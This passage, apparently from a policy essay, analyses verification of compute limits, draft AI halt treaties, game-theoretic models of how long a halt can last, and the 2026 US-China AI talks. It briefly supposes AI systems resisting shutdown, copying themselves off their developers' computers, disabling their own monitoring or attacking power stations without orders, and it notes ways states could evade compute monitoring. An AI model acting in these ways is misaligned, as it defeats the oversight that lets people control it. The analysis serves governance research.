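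Inspectors would also need to know whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. An operator could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could repeat a random sample in a data centre that both governments trusted. If an operator disguised a forbidden training run as 500 ordinary jobs, and inspectors repeated only 1% of all jobs, they would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the 500. This method works only for chips the inspectors know about, and it requires access to code and model weights.

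Limits on the connections between chips would make that access unnecessary. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer customers' written questions, which requires little outside communication, but it could not efficiently help train a large model. The limits might prevent some permitted work with images and video, and would become less effective if developers found ways to train models with less communication.

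Inspectors could also measure how much electricity the chips use. Scher and Thiergart think a cheat could defeat this check if inspectors relied on it alone, perhaps by running training 20% slower so that it looked like ordinary use. The check would be more reliable if inspectors could briefly examine the code and record how much power an approved job uses.

Research on algorithms would be the hardest part to verify. Governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and keep track of the hundreds or thousands of people with the necessary skills. A country might be able to hide a few of its best researchers without being noticed, but they would still need chips to test their ideas at scale.

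### Which tools are ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long some of these measures would take to prepare.

| Measure | Estimated preparation time |
|---|---|
| Register of chips' owners and locations | Less than 1 year |
| Inspectors who count and identify chips | Less than 1 year |
| Satellite searches for new data centres and chip factories | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Less than 2 years |
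| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years |
| Seals and other devices that reveal tampering with chips | 1 to 5 years |

Two years later, the more advanced tools are still in development. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot system to repeat declared jobs on a rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed*. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It describes the available methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing.

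*Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a LessWrong post by the user David (in Somerville), explains that the technical tools for verification are not ready. A treaty to stop training today would therefore probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

A halt that lets banks and hospitals keep using today's AI depends partly on verification technology that nobody has finished. Inspectors can easily confirm that a known data centre is switched off, but switching it off would be far more expensive than stopping only new training. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because inspectors with generous access can often make up for missing technology, but a government may have good reasons to refuse that access.

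### When openness is a danger

A government that intends to keep an agreement may still fear what inspectors will learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this fear is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain by attacking or building up its own forces. If any inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much to be safe, no agreement can work.

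In their model, some agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except whether a country was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other country would notice cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. This partly answers Aschenbrenner, who thinks the prize of superintelligence would be too tempting for a treaty to survive. But the model assumes that the agreement does not slow the response. A country that had dispersed its AI researchers during a halt would need time to bring them back.

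Coe and Vaynman find the problem in three periods. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. The obstruction left other governments unsure that Iraq had disarmed and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain refused general inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

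On this account, inspections are most dangerous when the forbidden activity is small, resembles civilian work and takes place near other secrets. A rival can easily see a large data centre but not the software inside it, and the same building may hold commercial and military secrets. Scher and Thiergart think the code and weights that inspectors would need to see could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. A rival could also use a detailed inspection report to choose which buildings to sabotage.

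Inspections would pose unequal risks to the two governments. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be riskier for a closed country, where the state controls the press and hides more about its economy and armed forces. Beijing might therefore object to inspections that Washington could tolerate. But American companies are ahead in AI, so they have more valuable secrets to lose.

Technology could reduce the danger that inspections expose secrets. A trusted data centre could repeat a job and report only whether its log was accurate, without showing either government the code. Limits on connections between chips would need no access to code at all. But each country would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a weakness in the equipment.

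### A treaty against large training runs

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would halt AI development well before superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the coalition and both sit on an executive council. The researchers want every other country to join too. They estimate that if only the two leaders agreed to halt, the next closest country could catch up within a couple of years.

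The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the operations DeepSeek used to train R1, which it released in January 2025. Countries could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

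The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the treaty's upper limit on a training run. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips could reach that limit in little more than a day, but would need about three years for a run 1,000 times as large. The treaty could therefore still work if inspectors missed a few chips, but not if they missed a large cluster for several years.

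Better algorithms would weaken these limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and developers could train it without monitoring. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brought a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

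For this reason, the draft would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. MIRI's researchers say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but consider them necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview many of them. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which might be evidence of secret research.

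If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could eventually act to disrupt its project. They could also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. The halt would last, potentially for decades, until researchers had a track record of solving the problems of controlling AI.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They also acknowledge that their plan is technically weaker because it leaves most chips in existence. A country that left the treaty could immediately resume frontier AI development in its data centres, whereas if every country had dismantled the industry, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. They keep the chips so that people can go on using current AI, and rely on the other members to respond quickly if a country leaves.

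### Plan A, with a pause in 2035

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, would let AI advance much further before a pause. Its central proposal, Plan A, is a fictional history that the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They let companies improve AI slowly until it matches the best human experts in 2035, then pause development until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who wrote the scenario, say that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the two governments' intervention.

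During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited facilities. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

The two plans treat research in opposite ways. MIRI would forbid the most dangerous work, while the AI Futures Project would publish it.

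| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When AI stops advancing | When the treaty takes effect | 2035 |
| Level of AI at that point | Close to today's | The best human experts |
| When development resumes | When it is safe, potentially after decades | 2040 |
| AI research | Ban on work towards superintelligence | Open to all |
| Strongest response to cheating | Disruption of the forbidden project | "Mutually assured compute destruction" |

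Publishing research would reduce the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors cannot steal an algorithm that is already public. It would also help outsiders notice dangerous work. But a cheating country could learn from everyone else's discoveries while hiding its own, and countries outside the agreement could use the published work too. Plan A therefore depends even more on finding every large collection of chips.

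The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. This would prevent one company or country from gaining too much power, but a cheater would also start very close to the front. The group adapts mutual assured destruction to computing hardware, calling this "mutually assured compute destruction". As under MAIM, the threat of destruction could deter a government that expected its rival to discover a breakout in time.

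### Why an agreement can run out of time

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long a voluntary halt could last. In the model, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. It learns from the leader, closing about 10.6% of the remaining capability gap each month, so its progress slows as there is less left to learn.

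If both countries keep the halt, the capability gap does not change. But in the model, companies continue to install chips, doubling their computing power every six months, so a breakout that begins later can use more chips and succeeds sooner. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. A government that monitored only the two countries' AI systems would not notice that it had lost more than half its time to respond.

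Gan combines this shrinking window with a game in which each country either pauses or advances. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from assumed payoffs and risks. Each country values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at another 4, which the two share equally if they both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

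Without monitoring, a halt is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance. Monitoring can change this because a country that discovers the other's breakout in time will restart its own programme. The threat to restart is credible because racing is then worth 1.0 to that country, while continuing to wait is worth only 0.6. A country that expects to be caught cheating therefore expects a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2.

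An agreement must then satisfy two conditions. The deterrence condition is that a country expects to gain nothing by cheating. If *q* is the chance of discovery within the response window, cheating is worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which is no more than 2.5 when *q* is at least 32%. Gan treats discoveries as random events that occur at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires:

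*m* × *w* ≥ 0.383

The participation condition is that both countries still prefer the agreement after paying for the monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a mutual race, and monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Both will join only if:

27*m* ≤ 1.5

The most monitoring they will accept is therefore about 0.056 discoveries a month, or one every 18 months on average. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.89 months, to deter cheating. With a shorter window, the burden of the monitoring needed for deterrence outweighs the agreement's benefit.

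| Month of the halt | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the halt after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A mutual race is worth 1.0, so both countries still prefer the halt at month 18 but not at month 24. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, they will no longer pay for enough monitoring to detect cheating, though detection may still be possible.

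Deterring a breakout takes much less monitoring than making sure it fails. At the minimum level needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. A cautious government might want to reduce that to 10%. At the start of the halt, this would require an *m* of about 0.19 and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The minimum is enough only if the rival weighs its options as the model assumes and values the prize no more than assumed.

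### Cheaper monitoring and closer rivals

The date changes considerably when Gan varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Last month in which the halt can hold |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot begin |
| Restarting takes two months instead of none | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
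| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot begin |

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the necessary window to 3.45 months. The halt then holds until month 31.8 of the planned 36, when it is too late for a breakout to succeed before development resumes. Doubling the cost raises the necessary window to 13.8 months, more than the 12 months the follower has at the outset. Work on verification tools could therefore determine whether an agreement is possible. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, also concludes that research now could reduce the costs and security concerns of future agreements.

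How quickly each side could restart matters too. Even a government that wanted the halt to last might keep researchers and computing power ready to resume work, as the United States kept ships and aircraft ready for atmospheric nuclear tests after the 1963 test ban. But the other side could see this as preparation to break the halt, and it would let a government that did break the halt move faster.

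Limits on new chips would address the problem more directly. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks during the halt only because computing power keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding chips, the window would stay the same length. MIRI's draft would track new chips but not stop their production, so its members would need either to limit new chips as well or to keep improving their monitoring. Secret progress in algorithms could shorten the window even if the number of chips stayed the same.

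When the rivals are more evenly matched, there is less time to detect cheating, even at the start of a halt. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the original example. The halt could not begin at the original monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the halt could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

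Evenly matched countries have less time to catch each other cheating, which complicates Goldstein and Salib's argument that a close contest favours a truce. In another version of the model, where the follower learns nothing from the leader and has a quarter of its computing power, an agreement can begin only if the follower is at least 4.9 months behind. The American lead in public models is three to eight months, so it could be above or below that minimum.

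If the two countries have equally capable AI, a country that cheats takes the lead as soon as it makes any progress, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not enough to win. If a country needed the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, the halt could last 12.4 months. If it needed only six, the halt could not begin. MIRI's earlier stopping point looks better by this measure, because a cheating country would probably need more progress to gain a decisive advantage. Under Plan A, the pause would start when AI already matches the best human experts and many companies have similar capabilities, so inspectors would have to detect cheating faster. The pause would also have to last 60 months, far longer than in any of Gan's examples.

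### A threat that may be too dangerous to carry out

The threat to restart is also less credible if racing is likely to end in catastrophe, because a government that discovers cheating may prefer to keep its own programme stopped. Gan's example avoids this problem by assuming a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race.

In the paper's main scenario, which is much more dangerous, a race from the start has an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% if both countries complete the 36-month pause. At the start of the pause, the leader would do better to wait than to answer a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to race becomes believable. The agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

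If the danger is milder, with a 28% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable from the beginning, but the halt is worth less to both countries. At the original monitoring cost, the halt could last only until month 0.1.

Fear of losing control of AI gives governments a reason to agree to a halt, but it can also weaken their threat to restart their own AI programmes if the other side cheats. Punishments that do not require a restart, such as sanctions or sabotage, would help, though sabotage could itself lead to war. MIRI's draft provides for both, whereas Gan's model allows only a restart.

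### How far to trust the dates

The 18.9-month figure depends on assumed inputs and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. If the leader expected to hold 60% of the power after a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from the agreement, and the halt would last only 2.9 months.

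The model also treats a follower as the winner once it passes the leader's frozen level. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months before resuming would still be first to build AI better than human scientists in every field, because its research is much faster. If all that mattered was who built such AI first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. The shorter deadline applies if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

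Even with affordable monitoring, neither side gains by halting if it expects the other to race, as in any trust dilemma. The model shows when an agreement could hold, but not how two suspicious governments would come to expect each other to keep it. It also assumes that every reported violation is genuine, although a false alarm could end a halt that both sides were observing.

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the secrets it might reveal, which are Coe and Vaynman's main concern. Suppose, in the example, that admitting inspectors also reduces each country's security by 0.5, a third of what it gains from mutual restraint. The necessary response window then rises from 6.89 to 10.3 months, and the agreement fails just before month six. If the loss were more than about 0.64, the countries would refuse to begin. Equipment that checked a data centre without exposing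 its code could reduce this loss, and might do more to make a halt acceptable than inspections that used fewer resources.

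## What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Better inspection equipment would help only if both governments wanted an agreement. Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in May, September and November 2026. Their governments have agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has promised to slow AI development.

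### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in more than eight years. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the summit had made talks about AI more practical. American observers were less impressed. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found few major new deals and expected strategic competition to continue unchanged. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels for consultation would achieve.

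The two countries were also quarrelling about AI that spring. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

In September, trade negotiators met in the United States to prepare for Xi's visit. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's commerce ministry called these talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already met separately on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

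On 24 September, the day after he arrived in Washington, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interprets Trump's words as opposition to new guardrails, though taken literally they would describe a halt. The same article describes the exchange as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

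### Two versions of one agreement

Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed in Washington. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text appeared a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI differ by only a few words.

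| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
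| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House says both sides agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because Trump dislikes the term "AI", as ChinaTechNews.com explains in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Super Intelligence Dialogue therefore covers AI in general, and its creation does not show that either government expects AI to become far better than humans.

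The White House uses "super intelligence" more broadly than most researchers do. This difference is harmless while officials only exchange views, but it would cause trouble in a treaty. A ban on super intelligence could cover a translation app as the White House uses the term, but would cover nothing that exists yet as most researchers use it.

Neither version of the AI passage mentions limits on training, common safety standards or inspections. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. Xinhua also reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

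The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the smaller steps mattered. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says the emphasis on working-level contacts could make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

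In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He said it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected officials to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Testing had not appeared in the September texts. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

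Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent risks from AI and ensure it always remained under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

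The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He later said, more narrowly, that no *major* operation should begin without human involvement. This narrower version, which also appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), would not rule out autonomous weapons in smaller operations.

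Either version would go further than the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But by 28 November, neither side had explained how the new understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

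BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, but Bessent's account offers little support for it. By early December, there was also no clear public sign that the dialogue's promised November session had taken place. Officials may have met privately or counted the Shenzhen summit as that session.

| Subject | What officials have announced | What remains unclear |
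|---|---|---|
| Risks and benefits of AI | A regular exchange of views | Whether the November session took place |
| Serious incidents | A direct channel for alerts | What counts as an incident and what follows an alert |
| Tests before release | Bessent expects the two sides to share good practice | Whether either will change its tests or share results |
| Military decisions | Bessent says both leaders want humans involved | What involvement means and how anyone could check it |
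| Speed of AI development | No commitment | Whether either government would discuss a limit |

### When a government would send an alert

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The comparison fits an incident that one country might mistake for an attack. For example, if an American AI system broke into Chinese power stations without orders, Washington would have a strong reason to tell Beijing quickly, because silence could bring retaliation.

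A government would have less reason to report a failure that its rival had not noticed. If a Chinese model resisted shutdown inside a laboratory, alerting Washington would reveal how capable the model was and how poorly its developers controlled it. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections applies here too.

The original American proposal covered only threats to national security, so it might have excluded failures inside laboratories until they caused damage outside. Those failures may be the incidents most relevant to a halt, because a government that learned its rival was struggling to control AI would have better evidence that both were in danger.

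The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which incidents require an alert. These might include an AI system copying itself outside its developer's computers or disabling its own monitoring. So far, public statements do not even specify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

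### What each government says about control

Xi has spoken more directly than Trump about keeping AI under human control, and the concern also appears in Chinese policy documents. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, lists the possibility of future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. This is close to what Western researchers mean by "loss of control".

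But Chinese officials have not reached the same conclusion as advocates of a halt. The framework recommends managing the risks while development continues. Xi has called for AI to always remain under human control, which, taken strictly, could rule out any system that developers were not sure they could control. He has not committed China to that rule, and "human control" can also refer to weapons or to preventing misuse.

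Beijing also wants a different forum from Washington, though both accept direct talks, at least for now. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the bilateral dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Kratsios welcomed dialogue too, but said it must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control".

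Bessent's wish to keep human judgment in command resembles Xi's language, but Trump has said that beating China matters most in AI. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Public statements are weak evidence of whether a government would join a halt, because a government gives up little by making them. Suppose American officials see a 40% chance that China is willing to pause. Suppose also that China would call for human control 95% of the time if it were willing and 80% of the time if it meant to race. Hearing the call should then raise the officials' estimate only to 44%, below the 48% needed for a pause in the trust dilemma from Roussel and colleagues' model.

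American officials would learn more from an action that China would be unlikely to take if it planned to keep racing. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that China is willing to cooperate. Suppose also that a willing China would open a large data centre to inspectors 60% of the time, and a racing China only 10% of the time. Seeing China do so would raise their estimate to 80%. The same reasoning applies to Chinese officials who hear Bessent call for cooperation.

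### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Several writers doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. Stokes's finding that AGI is not yet the guiding aim of China's AI community supports their view, as does the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which focuses on spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life.

China's purchases of American chips also suggest that it is planning for the longer term. Bessent said in November that China could buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but had placed few orders, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. A government that hoped to reach superintelligence within two years would probably want every good chip it could get, rather than accept a shortage now to depend less on the United States later.

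The evidence has limits, though. Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, so weak H200 orders don't necessarily mean they need little computing power. Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, are clearly trying to reach the frontier, whatever their government's main aim. A secret state project might also leave little public evidence.

The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants to stay close to the United States and profit from AI, and has not made superintelligence a national goal. If so, a narrow ban on superintelligence would interfere less with China's economic plans than a halt to all frontier AI. But Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if Beijing came to believe American talk of a race.

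### Chip controls during the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent argued that American technological leadership was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The meeting went ahead anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly encounter in which Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But the leaders left their disputes over chips unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improved relations.

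Chip controls could help or hinder a halt. By Gan's reasoning, they would lengthen the response window and make an agreement easier to police. But they also add to Chinese suspicion of any American proposal to stop.

China objects to US controls on chip exports and would probably ask the United States to relax them in return for joining a halt. But more chips would help China catch up faster if it broke the agreement, so American officials would need stronger monitoring just as they gave up their main source of pressure. They could offer another concession, such as lower tariffs, or allow China more chips only in data centres that inspectors could visit.

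### How the record fits the three positions

The events of 2026 best fit the view that rivalry keeps both countries racing. Each government wants to reduce certain shared dangers, but neither has given up any planned advance in AI. American policy is closest to the approach of Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, who want the United States to widen its lead while talking to China about safety.

Yet the record does not show that racing is inevitable. Two racing governments could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. To find out which, one government would have to make a believable offer to stop if the other did. Its rival would want to accept in a trust dilemma, but would refuse or plan to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly made such an offer.

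The idea that threats of sabotage are holding the two countries back has less support. Chip controls slow China, but they are not a threat to destroy a Chinese project that comes close to superintelligence. The incident channel could still be useful in a standoff involving such threats, because a government could use it to explain an accident before its rival retaliated.

The dialogue resembles the cooperation that Rendall and colleagues prefer to a halt. If the United States helps China test its models, Americans become safer from Chinese accidents, and neither country has to stop developing frontier AI. Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding. Officials can separate some safety measures from the rivalry, but not a halt, because its purpose would be to limit the competition.

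### What would move the talks towards a halt

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the two sides discuss slowing AI progress, which Amodei calls "pacing the frontier." This would not require a new institution, since their existing dialogue already covers AI risks.

There are good reasons to doubt that the discussion would slow AI development. Trump opposes new limits, and Bessent regards the American lead as a form of defence. The governments would also have to decide what to limit. A limit on computing power would become less effective as algorithms improved, while a limit on capability would depend on tests that developers might game.

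They would also disagree about who should slow down. China would remain behind if both countries improved their AI at the same rate, but it could catch up if only the United States slowed down. Leavy makes a similar objection to Amodei's plan. One compromise, similar to the outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would let China reach the current American level before both countries slowed down. American officials would find this hard to accept after spending years trying to preserve their lead.

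A real first step towards a halt would require each government to give up something it would otherwise do, in a way the other could check. By this standard the dialogue and the incident channel are only preparation, since a country can exchange views, share testing methods and send alerts while developing AI as fast as it can. The military understanding involves some restraint, but outsiders have no obvious way to check it, and it covers how armed forces use AI, not how capable AI becomes.

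The two governments could start with a temporary ban on fully automated AI research. They would have to agree on what counts as human involvement and admit inspectors to the largest data centres. The ban would show whether either country was willing to accept a delay and some intrusion to keep AI under control.

Some preparation could begin without a ban. For example, exchanging even part of the chip register that Scher and Thiergart describe would reveal more about each government's intentions than another joint statement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, although the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

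## Can fear of uncontrolled AI displace race framing?

On 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, Bessent explained why the United States would not stop: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). This is race framing, which describes AI policy as a contest that one country must win before another does. A politician who uses it can accept that AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow it down.

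### How a warning becomes a reason to hurry

A warning that AI could escape human control also implies that AI will be very powerful. Listeners who worry mainly about accidents take this as a reason to slow down, while those who worry mainly about China conclude that China may soon have something very powerful. An AI model that can break into a company's network by accident could also do it on a general's orders, so news of such a break-in can support either conclusion. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the harm from losing control matters only relative to the value of winning, so a warning that raises both by the same proportion doesn't change a government's choice.

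Race framing also puts the burden of proof on people who propose American restraint. They have to show that China would stop too, which no senator or scientist can promise, while people who want to go faster don't have to show anything about China's plans.

The race framing also doesn't settle what winning would require. Biden's officials restricted chip exports to keep China from reaching AGI first. Under Trump, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said America would win if the world ran on American technology, and Nvidia used a similar argument for selling more chips abroad. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* covers both policies. In it, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

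### Who promotes the race

The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and three colleagues trace how technology companies have used the idea of a race. Some of their examples predate ChatGPT. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

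Companies have since used the argument against particular laws. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. Lobbyists and advertisers made the same case for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to an article in Lawfare.

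Other researchers have found the pattern in official records. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Anthropic and Google also used the language of national competition in their comments on the Action Plan. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, calls the theme "AI nationalism". Its author finds that industry witnesses often presented hostility between countries as natural, and that Altman linked lightly regulated AI to American values by talking about small businesses.

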